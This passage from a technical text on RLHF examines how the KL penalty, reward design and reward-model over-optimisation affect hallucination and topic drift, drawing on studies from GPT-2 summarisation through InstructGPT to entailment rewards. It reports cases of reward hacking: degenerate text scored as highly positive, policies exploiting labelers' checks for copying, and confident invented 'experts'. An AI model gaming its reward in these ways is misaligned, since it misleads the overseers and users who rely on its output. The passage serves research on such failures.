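Ziegler and colleagues worked with GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Two of their tasks were about style: to continue a passage from a book in a positive tone, or with vivid physical description. The other two were summarisation, of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and of posts from the forum Reddit. (The Reddit dataset is known as TL;DR, after the abbreviation for "too long; didn't read" with which people there introduce their own summaries.)

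For style, 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train a model whose continuations labelers preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for positive tone and 86% for description. Labelers also preferred the model trained on human judgments to one trained against a sentiment classifier, itself trained on Amazon product reviews, in 77% of cases.

A practical problem was that two runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference policy, which made them hard to compare. In the style experiments the program therefore adjusted $\beta$ during training to reach a chosen divergence $\kappa$. With $\kappa_t$ for the divergence from the reference policy measured at update $t$, the rule is

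$$\beta_{t+1}=\Big(1+\frac{e_t}{10}\Big)\beta_t,\qquad e_t=\min\Big\{0.2,\;\max\Big\{-0.2,\;\frac{\kappa_t}{\kappa}-1\Big\}\Big\}$$

If the target is 10 nats and the measured divergence is 9, the error $e_t$ is −0.1 and $\beta$ falls by 1%. At 15 nats the relative error is 0.5, but the formula caps it at 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by only 2%. At that rate, $\beta$ takes at least 35 updates to double. The adaptive version of PPO from 2017 changed its coefficient much more sharply, and its target was for divergence from the old policy, not the reference policy.

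The KL targets were 10 nats for positive tone and 6 for description. At 10 nats, the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the reference policy to write one of its own typical continuations, which is a factor of about 1.5 per token over 24 tokens.

When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on the sentiment classifier's score alone, without the KL penalty, it produced the same continuation for three unrelated passages, a string of words that included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this kind of output 99.97% positive. Adding an entropy bonus made the continuations vary a little more, but they were still gibberish. So the text in the other runs stayed readable because the model stayed close to the reference policy. The example is also the clearest case of topic drift in the paper, since the continuation had nothing to do with any of the passages.

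But the KL penalty does not guarantee that the text stays on topic. In one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while the KL term kept pulling the policy towards natural language. The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the passage it was continuing. Ziegler and colleagues described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The language stayed natural, but the policy abandoned the topic because a strong enough reward for changing the subject can outweigh the penalty.

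### Copying and truthfulness

For the summaries, Ziegler and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit, and collected 60,000 human labels per dataset. Their instructions to labelers described a summary as bad if it included information not in the source, so the experiment was an early test of whether training on human preferences reduces hallucination.

The policies learned to copy. On Reddit posts, 71% of the sentences in their summaries came whole from the source, and on news articles 98% did. Nothing in the model's design favoured copying. The policies also chose what to copy, and usually skipped greetings and other preambles. The researchers then checked 30 summaries per model and dataset themselves, counting a summary as accurate if the source supported every statement in it:

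| Model | Accurate Reddit summaries | Accurate news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Pretrained, then PPO | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| SFT on human-written summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| SFT, then PPO | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

A sentence copied from an article is usually faithful to it. The SFT models paraphrased instead, and did so badly, often swapping names or merging several sentences in ways that changed the meaning.

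The reward produced the increase from 6 accurate summaries to 26 or 29. The KL penalty cannot explain it, because the penalty discouraged any move away from the reference policy, which for those runs was the pretrained model, and that model was wrong four times out of five.

It is less certain what the reward measured. Labelers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, and they liked the first three sentences of the source even better. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked for copying, which is much faster than checking facts. If so, the policies became accurate because they were rewarded for copying, and copied text tends to be accurate. Checking for copying would be useless on a task where the prompt does not contain the answer.

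PPO improved accuracy much less when it started from the SFT model, adding three accurate summaries on Reddit and one on news. Copying was also rarer in these runs, at 6% and 30% of sentences. This may be because the KL penalty now tied the policy to a model that paraphrases. But the starting point changed along with the reference policy, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, and 30 summaries is a small sample.

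The reward model's training data also mattered. In one version, labelers compared only texts from the original model, so the reward model was never trained on the new kinds of text that the policy began to produce. This worked for style tasks, but the summaries of Reddit posts were often inaccurate.

### The reward for each token

Both parts of the shaped reward belong to the whole completion, but PPO assigns a reward to every token. The score from the reward model exists only once the text is complete, so the program gives it to the last token. The log-ratio in the KL penalty, on the other hand, is a sum over tokens, so each token can carry its own share:

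$$r_t=-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\;+\;\begin{cases}r(x,y) & \text{if } t=T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Take a completion of three tokens with log-probability ratios of 0.5, −0.1 and 1.2, a final score of 0.9 and $\beta=0.1$:

| Token | Log ratio | KL share | Score | Token reward | Reward from here to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.74 |
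| 2 | −0.1 | +0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.12 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The token rewards add up to 0.74, which is the score of 0.9 minus 0.1 times the total log ratio of 1.6. The policy is 3.3 times as likely as the reference policy to produce the third token in that context, which results in a penalty of 0.12. The second token receives a small bonus because the policy is slightly less likely than the reference policy to produce it. The critic learns to predict the value in the last column, averaged over possible continuations, so its predictions have to include future penalties as well as the final score.

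The KL penalty applies to the specific tokens where the policy and the reference policy disagree, while the score covers the whole text. But the penalty does not locate errors. If the third token is a false year that both policies write equally often, its log ratio is zero and it incurs no penalty. If it is the correct year, and the policy has learned to write it 3.3 times as often as the reference policy, the penalty is 0.12. The policy will keep the correction only if the reward for it exceeds this penalty.

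### From summaries to instructions

Ziegler and colleagues blamed data quality for the copying. They had collected labels continuously while the policy trained, which made careless labelers hard to catch in time. They proposed collecting the comparisons in batches instead, with the reward model frozen while PPO runs.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) adopted this plan for Reddit summaries. The policy started from an SFT model trained on the same dataset. For each post, labelers compared pairs of summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the human-written originals. The developers trained a reward model on these comparisons, ran PPO against it, and could then repeat all three steps with the new policy. Using several sources gave the reward model a wider range of texts than the initial policy alone would write.

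Even two researchers on the project chose the same summary only 73% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A reward model trained on such choices learns an average of people's differing preferences, of which accuracy is only one part.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to almost anything customers typed into OpenAI's service. The team started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and employed about 40 contractors. SFT used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked four to nine completions each, and each ranking gave the reward model 6 to 36 pairs to learn from. PPO then ran on 31,000 customer prompts without human labels.

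The policy started from an SFT model, which also served as the reference policy. A single reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the outputs of all three sizes of policy, and the critic started as a copy of it. PPO's clip range was 0.2, the same as in the robot experiments, and $\beta$ was 0.02, so one additional point of reward offset the penalty for 50 nats of divergence. Training used 256,000 completions in 500 batches of 512, with a single pass over each batch.

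The labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. Training the largest model this way took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining.

When Ouyang and colleagues varied the KL coefficient $\beta$ and asked people to rate the output, values around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best, and both 0 and 2 gave poor results. They describe the penalty's purpose as limiting over-optimisation of the reward model, where the score rises but people would not see an improvement.

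### The pretraining term

PPO made the models worse at some standard tests, in particular at answering questions about a given passage. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an alignment tax. To reduce it, they mixed ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning, so that the objective became

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\!\left[r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\ln\pi(z)\big]$$

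where $z$ is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data and $\gamma$, here 27.8, sets the weight of the new term. (It is unrelated to the discount $\gamma$ in advantage estimation.) For every completion that the policy generated, the program also trained it on eight pieces of pretraining text. They called the version with this term PPO-ptx, and "InstructGPT" normally means that version.

The new pretraining term restored test scores that a stronger KL penalty could not. On the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues removed the term, used the original GPT-3 as the reference policy and raised $\beta$ as far as 2, a hundred times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, but scores on two reading tests, SQuADv2 and DROP, did not fully recover.

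This failure is surprising because the reference policy in that experiment was the model whose abilities PPO had damaged. One likely reason is that the training prompts were customer requests, mostly for open-ended writing, and a policy can stay close to GPT-3 on such requests while it changes on reading tests. The pretraining term and the KL penalty also measure the divergence in different directions. Maximising $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\ln\pi(z)]$ is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(D_{\text{pretrain}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which becomes large when the policy stops producing something that is common in the data. The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, increases little when the policy stops producing something the reference policy would produce.

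### Hallucination in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination with closed-domain prompts, which should be answered using only information in the input, such as requests to summarise a text or answer a question from it. Labelers marked whether each completion added anything else. The paper's headline result is a hallucination rate of 21% for InstructGPT, compared with 41% for GPT-3, which looks like strong evidence that reinforcement learning reduces hallucination.

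The comparison leaves out the SFT stage. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's announcement of the same models, gives hallucination rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT model and 17.2% for InstructGPT, with the three model sizes combined. SFT cut the rate by about four fifths, and it then more than doubled after PPO. The paper gives a higher rate for InstructGPT, 21%, and the difference is not explained, but both figures are far above 7.8%. The announcement does not report results for PPO without the pretraining term, so its figures cannot be used to work out how much of the increase came from that term.

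The KL penalty was active throughout, with an SFT model as the reference policy. In Ziegler's summaries, the reference policy was less accurate than the trained policy, so the penalty could only hold back progress. Here the SFT model was the more faithful of the two, and a strong enough penalty would have kept the policy near it but removed most of the gains in preference. At 0.02, the penalty was too weak to do so. The tests with other values of $\beta$ measured reward, quality ratings and benchmark scores but not hallucination, so the paper does not show how a stronger penalty would have affected it.

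The increase must have come from something in the reward or the pretraining term, and the labelers' instructions are one possible cause. They told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when comparing completions for the reward model, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. A fuller answer with an unsupported detail could therefore win a comparison in training and count as a hallucination afterwards. The paper does not test this explanation.

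A low hallucination rate can also mean that a model says very little. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions ("Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?"), PPO did much better than SFT. The benchmark separates answers that are merely true, which include refusals to comment, from answers that are true and informative. For the largest models, with few-shot scores on the two reading tests added:

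| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| SQuADv2, F1 score | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, F1 score | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

Nearly half of the SFT model's true answers were uninformative, while almost all of the PPO model's were informative. The same kind of training was associated with fewer false answers to general questions but more invented details in answers about a given text. Whether PPO "reduces hallucination" therefore depends on which of these two errors is counted, and on whether the comparison is with GPT-3 or the SFT model.

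Preference training also taught the models to hedge. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour answers that sound cautious. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the largest InstructGPT replied that there was no clear answer and then described what "some experts believe" about the benefits. It added that no hard evidence supported these theories, but it had invented the experts. The prompt was hand-picked to show a weakness, but the answer does show that a cautious tone, which labelers can see at a glance, may earn a reward that the facts do not justify.

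The pretraining term made the model less truthful. On TruthfulQA, PPO-ptx gave fewer true answers than plain PPO in all nine combinations of three model sizes and three prompt formats. For the smallest model with the standard format, the share of true answers fell from 54.6% to 29.7%, slightly below GPT-3's 31.2%. Truthfulness probably fell because the pretraining data contains the popular misconceptions that the benchmark tests for, and training on that data makes the model more likely to repeat them. The term also restored most of the lost reading ability, because it pulls the policy towards everything in the pretraining data, correct or not.

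## What the KL penalty can and cannot prevent, 2022–2024

Ouyang and colleagues tried several values of $\beta$ but did not measure hallucination at each one. Theory can fill part of that gap, because the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective has an exact formula. For any reward and reference policy, the formula gives the share of false answers that would remain if training fully succeeded.

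### The optimal policy

For one prompt, which the notation leaves out here, the average reward and the penalty combine into a single sum over completions:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The right-hand side is almost a KL divergence, except that the values in the last denominator do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ gives a proper distribution:

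$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only if $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training.

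In the earlier example, the reference policy wrote two completions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and only the second earned a reward of 1. With $\beta=1$, multiplying the second probability by $e$ and rescaling gives the optimal policy, which writes that completion 40% of the time. Its objective is 0.295, slightly above the 0.277 of an even split. With $\beta=0.1$, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the optimal policy writes the second completion almost every time.

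For any two completions $a$ and $b$, $Z$ cancels and leaves a rule about odds:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

### Correct answers, false answers and abstentions

As a hypothetical example of hallucination, suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 30% of the time, answers falsely 60% of the time, and says it does not know the other 10%. With $\beta=0.5$, a reward of 1 multiplies a response's probability by $e^2$, or 7.39, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

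One reward pays 1 for any confident answer, true or false, and 0 for an abstention. The three weights are then 2.217, 4.433 and 0.1, which rescale to 33%, 66% and 1%. Another reward pays 1 for correct answers and for abstentions, and 0 for false answers. The optimal policies are:

| Reward pays 1 for | β | Correct | False | Abstention | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference policy) | – | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0 |
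| any confident answer | 0.5 | 33% | 66% | 1% | 0.06 |
| correct answers and abstentions | 0.5 | 62% | 17% | 21% | 0.39 |
| correct answers and abstentions | 2 | 39% | 48% | 13% | 0.03 |

With the same $\beta$, the share of false answers rises under one reward and falls by more than two thirds under the other. Raising $\beta$ to 2 undoes most of that improvement, bringing the share back up to 48%. The policy with the fewest false answers is also the furthest from the reference policy.

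Under the reward for confidence, two out of three confident answers are false whatever the value of $\beta$, because the odds of true to false stay at 1 to 2. In general, whenever the reward scores true and false completions equally, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between them. (If scores vary within each group, the odds stay the same when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference policy is the same for both groups.) The second reward gives correct answers and abstentions the same score, so their odds remain 3 to 1.

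Keeping the odds fixed is still useful. Without a penalty, every policy that never abstains earns the maximum reward for confidence, including one whose answers are all false. Random variation in training could move the policy towards that one, and nothing in the objective would counteract the change. The KL penalty would counteract it, but would equally resist a chance move towards true answers.

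The same rule applies to topic drift. Suppose the reference policy digresses in 1% of its completions. If the reward does not depend on topic, the optimal policy also digresses 1% of the time. If digressions earn one extra point of reward, perhaps because they make answers longer, the rate of digression rises to 7% at $\beta=0.5$ and to more than 99% at $\beta=0.1$.

A small reduction in the penalty coefficient $\beta$ can sharply raise the probability of a very rare completion. If the reference policy writes a completion once in a billion times, and its reward is one point above that of everything else, its probability stays below one in a hundred million at $\beta=0.5$ but reaches 33% at $\beta=0.05$ and 99% at $\beta=0.04$. A strong penalty therefore suppresses such a completion whether it is gibberish that happens to get a high score from the reward model or the correct answer to a question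 that the reference policy nearly always gets wrong.

A small divergence also limits how much the share of false answers can change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the difference in probability that two policies can assign to any set of completions to at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At 0.02 nats, the share of false answers can rise or fall by at most 10 percentage points. At the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed when training for positive tone, the bound is above 100%, so it doesn't limit the change at all.

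### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. The objective equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so training amounts to variational inference, which approximates a posterior by minimising a divergence from it.

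The Bayesian reading is literal for some rewards. In one of the paper's examples, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy is then the reference policy's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive. A perfect detector of falsehood would work the same way if it gave false answers a reward of minus infinity and everything else a reward of zero. The three-answer example would then end at 75% correct answers and 25% abstentions.

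Without the KL term, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the completion with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it is separate from reward hacking, since it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text. Collapse matters for hallucination because it destroys information about uncertainty. A user can see that a policy is unsure if it gives three different dates when asked the same question several times, but a collapsed policy gives the same date each time, even if the reference policy was unsure.

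Korbak and colleagues also argue that the standard recipe succeeds because it minimises a divergence rather than because it maximises reward. They point out that maximising reward alone leads to degenerate text, while methods outside reinforcement learning that minimise a different divergence from a target distribution give comparable results. This convincingly explains why the text stays fluent and varied. It explains less about whether the text is true, because the target distribution also depends on the reward, and in the three-answer example the choice of reward determined whether false answers became more or less common.

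The Bayesian reading also separates two kinds of failure. The target $\pi^*$ may be wrong because the reward does not capture what people want, or training may fail to reach $\pi^*$.

### Training that stops short of the optimum

The second failure is the main objection to drawing conclusions from the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes PPO as "one approximate optimizer" for the penalised objective. The quality of this approximation can be tested, because the optimal policy for a given $\beta$ has the highest average reward of all policies with the same divergence. If another method earns more reward than PPO at the same divergence, PPO has not reached the optimum.

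*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports such a test on a sentiment task. Its method, DPO, has the same objective as PPO but fits the policy directly to human comparisons, without sampling completions during training. Across 22 runs of several methods, DPO reached a higher true reward than PPO at a given divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward itself, so a bad reward model cannot explain PPO's shortfall in that case. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports a similar gap for a variant that spreads the reward over the tokens of a completion instead of giving it all to the last one. At almost every divergence, the variant achieved a higher reward than the ordinary method, whose policy moved too far from the reference policy and then had to move part of the way back.

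Part of the explanation is that an update directly lowers a completion's probability only if the model samples that completion. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues demonstrated this in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025). They had DistilGPT2, a small model, continue the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. The outputs were so short that the researchers could calculate the total probability of offensive ones exactly. PPO and RLOO reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. A method that trained a second model to find low-reward outputs reduced it much further, with nearly the same average reward.

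Rare false statements probably persist for the same reason. InstructGPT's training used 256,000 completions for 31,000 prompts, or about eight per prompt. A false answer with a 1% probability on one prompt would most likely not appear among those eight, so training could reduce that probability only through what the policy learned from other prompts.

The formula is therefore best read as a description of the policy that the objective favors. In the three-answer example, a run with the second reward starts at 60% false answers and may stop well before it reaches 17%. The odds between equally rewarded answers can also shift during training, because all completions share the same parameters. Experiments that measure factuality at different values of $\beta$ came later.

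### Over-optimisation of the reward model

The other failure, a reward that does not capture what people want, is hard to measure because human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treated its score as the true measure of quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of completions, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised policies against the proxies. They could score any completion with both models at almost no cost.

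They optimised with PPO and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ completions from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a known KL divergence from the original policy, $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats for $n=1000$.

With both methods the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, as in Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$ and the gold score set to zero at the start, the curves that fitted were

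$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ are different for each method and depend on the proxy. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and is back at zero when $d$ is $e$ times as large. In terms of KL divergence, a policy that goes about 7.4 times as far as the best stopping point has lost everything it gained. (The same formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it cannot be right for very small divergences.) The best-of-$n$ formula came from data up to $n=1000$ and correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

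Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher gold score. Both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

One of the paper's sample questions, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows over-optimisation producing nonsense. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of ten answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of a hundred described a tornado with a "spinning jet" and sharp debris, and had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. So even the gold score does not measure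 correctness. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out human labelers' own errors. Those errors include being impressed by confident false answers.

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in all their reinforcement learning runs except the ones that tested it. In those, the policy and the proxy reward model both had 1.2 billion parameters, and only the strength of the penalty varied. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference policy, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, which they compare to early stopping. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. This suggests that the penalty limits how far a policy moves from the reference but does not improve its text at a given distance.

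Gao's result is compatible with Ouyang and colleagues' finding that human ratings were poor at $\beta=0$, because removing the penalty in a run of fixed length may let the policy go past its best point. It also weakens the argument that divergence minimisation explains the recipe's success, since Gao's policies improved without any explicit penalty before they got worse.

The result comes from one set-up, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be sensitive to hyperparameters. Their runs without a penalty were still constrained, because PPO also restrains each update relative to the old policy. They could not explain why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports better results with explicit penalties of a different design. On a helpfulness task, standard PPO won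 81% of comparisons against the initial model, while a version with two KL penalties won 88%, or 90% when it also kept PPO's clipping. A language model judged these comparisons, so they are evidence of how helpful the responses seemed, not of whether they were true.

### The square root and the amount of data

Gao's curves are functions of the square root of the KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the average reward grows roughly in proportion to this square root during training, and they list it as something their theory does not yet explain. The square root follows from the formula for $\pi^*$ if the rewards of the reference policy's completions have a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying that distribution by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling moves its mean up by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves its width unchanged. The divergence is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$,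 so

$$\text{gain in mean reward}=\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

Doubling the gain requires four times the divergence. This covers only the rise, and only for the reward that the policy actually optimises.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the limit that comes from the preference data. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, and the developer learns about these rewards only from $M$ comparisons. With a divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the gain in gold reward cannot exceed

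$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with $p=1$, the most favourable case, 600 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 support 5.2. Moving further from the reference policy than the logarithm allows cannot raise this limit, and it risks over-optimisation. The right strength of the KL penalty therefore depends on how much preference data the reward model has seen.

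Aouad and colleagues tested the data term with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They took 8,192 responses per prompt from a fixed model, without training any policies, and either picked the best by proxy score or reweighted them by $e^{r/\beta}$ to approximate the optimal policy. For the smallest proxy, the best gold score followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$ closely ($R^2=0.992$), but $\ln M$ fitted almost as well (0.990).

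### Heavy-tailed errors

Normally distributed rewards make large gains expensive. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked what happens when extreme rewards are less rare. They split the proxy reward $U$ into the true utility $V$ and an error $X$, so that $U=V+X$. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

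$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for all } t>0$$

They prove that if the reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The proof slightly raises the probability of extreme rewards. Suppose that a completion from the reference policy has a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for $t \ge 1$. A reward above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion completions. A policy that produces such completions 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, gains about 15 points of average reward for a divergence of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of one million and a frequency of one in 100,000, the gain is the same but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the rewards were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, this gain would require 150 nats.

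In these policies, nearly every completion is what the reference policy would have written. If the true utility is light-tailed, its average cannot rise noticeably above the reference policy's when the divergence is this small. The training reward is very high but the policy is no more useful than before, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. For hallucination, this would mean that reward rises hugely while false answers stay about as common as at the start. The formula for $\pi^*$ also fails here, because a heavy tail makes $Z$ infinite for every $\beta$ and no optimal policy exists.

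The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training need not find them. They also tested whether two real reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, meet the theorem's condition. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. If a policy wrote the best of these sequences 1% of the time, its KL divergence from the Llama model would be 13.35 nats and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points. The two models thus appear to be light-tailed, although no search can cover the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences.

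If the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of the true utility, and the utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's utility grow without bound. Gao's gold scores fell, however, so at least one of these assumptions must have failed there. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error was not independent of utility. A reward model that overrates confident answers makes its largest errors on confident falsehoods, where utility is low. Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, yet strong selection for the proxy still returns the average utility to its starting value.

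Catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur when the reward has an upper limit. Checks that score answers 1 or 0 have such a limit, and so do both rewards in the three-answer example, including the one that gives credit for false answers.

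## Rewards against unsupported and off-topic text, 2023–2024

If a reward gives credit to false answers, the KL penalty can at best preserve the reference policy's accuracy. In 2023 and early 2024, researchers therefore tried changing the reward. They tested a classifier that checks summaries against their articles, separate reward models for irrelevant and for false text, and a reward model that gives low scores to unfamiliar facts. The figures apply only to the models tested, which were T5 and Llama 2 models with at most 11 billion parameters, modest even then. Most runs kept a KL penalty alongside the new reward. Several comparisons changed either the reward or the penalty while holding the other fixed, which InstructGPT's hallucination figures did not do.

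### Entailment as the reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an entailment classifier as a task reward, to judge whether a summary follows from its article. They took an existing classifier with 11 billion parameters, which had learned entailment from general examples rather than from summaries. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to "entailed". A single weight $\alpha$ mixes it with the KL penalty:

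$$R(x,y)=(1-\alpha)\,\ln P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)\;-\;\alpha\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Raising $\alpha$ strengthens the penalty and weakens the reward. Dividing the objective by $1-\alpha$ gives the usual form with $\beta=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Roit and colleagues used $\alpha$ values of 0.1 and 0.2 for their main models. These correspond to $\beta$ values of about 0.11 and 0.25, so the second penalty is more than twice as strong as the first relative to the reward.

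Because the reward is a log-probability, the optimal policy has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;P(\text{entailed}\mid x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

The exponent is 4 at $\alpha=0.2$ and 9 at $\alpha=0.1$. If the classifier gives one summary twice the entailment probability of another, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the first over the second by 16 at $\alpha=0.2$ and by 512 at $\alpha=0.1$. But if the classifier gives a faithful summary and an unfaithful one the same entailment probability, their relative odds don't change.

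The training algorithm was an actor-critic method, in effect REINFORCE with a critic and generalised advantage estimation ($\lambda=0.95$), without PPO's probability ratio or clip. Roit and colleagues summed the KL penalty over the whole summary instead of applying it token by token, and found that this made training more stable. The critic began as a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer. It trained alone for the first 5,000 of 20,000 steps, because an untrained critic would have damaged a policy that could already summarise. The reinforcement learning stage needed articles but no human-written summaries.

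Most of the experiments used XSum, a set of about 200,000 BBC news articles in which each article's opening sentence serves as the summary and the rest as the source. Opening sentences often contain a name or figure that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so a model that imitates them learns to add unsupported details. Roit and colleagues had people check a sample, and the raters judged the opening sentence fully supported by the rest of the article in only 23.6% of ratings.

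The table gives the results for the largest model, T5-XXL. Human raters judged 100 summaries per model, with three raters for each summary. "Attributed" means the article supports everything in the summary.

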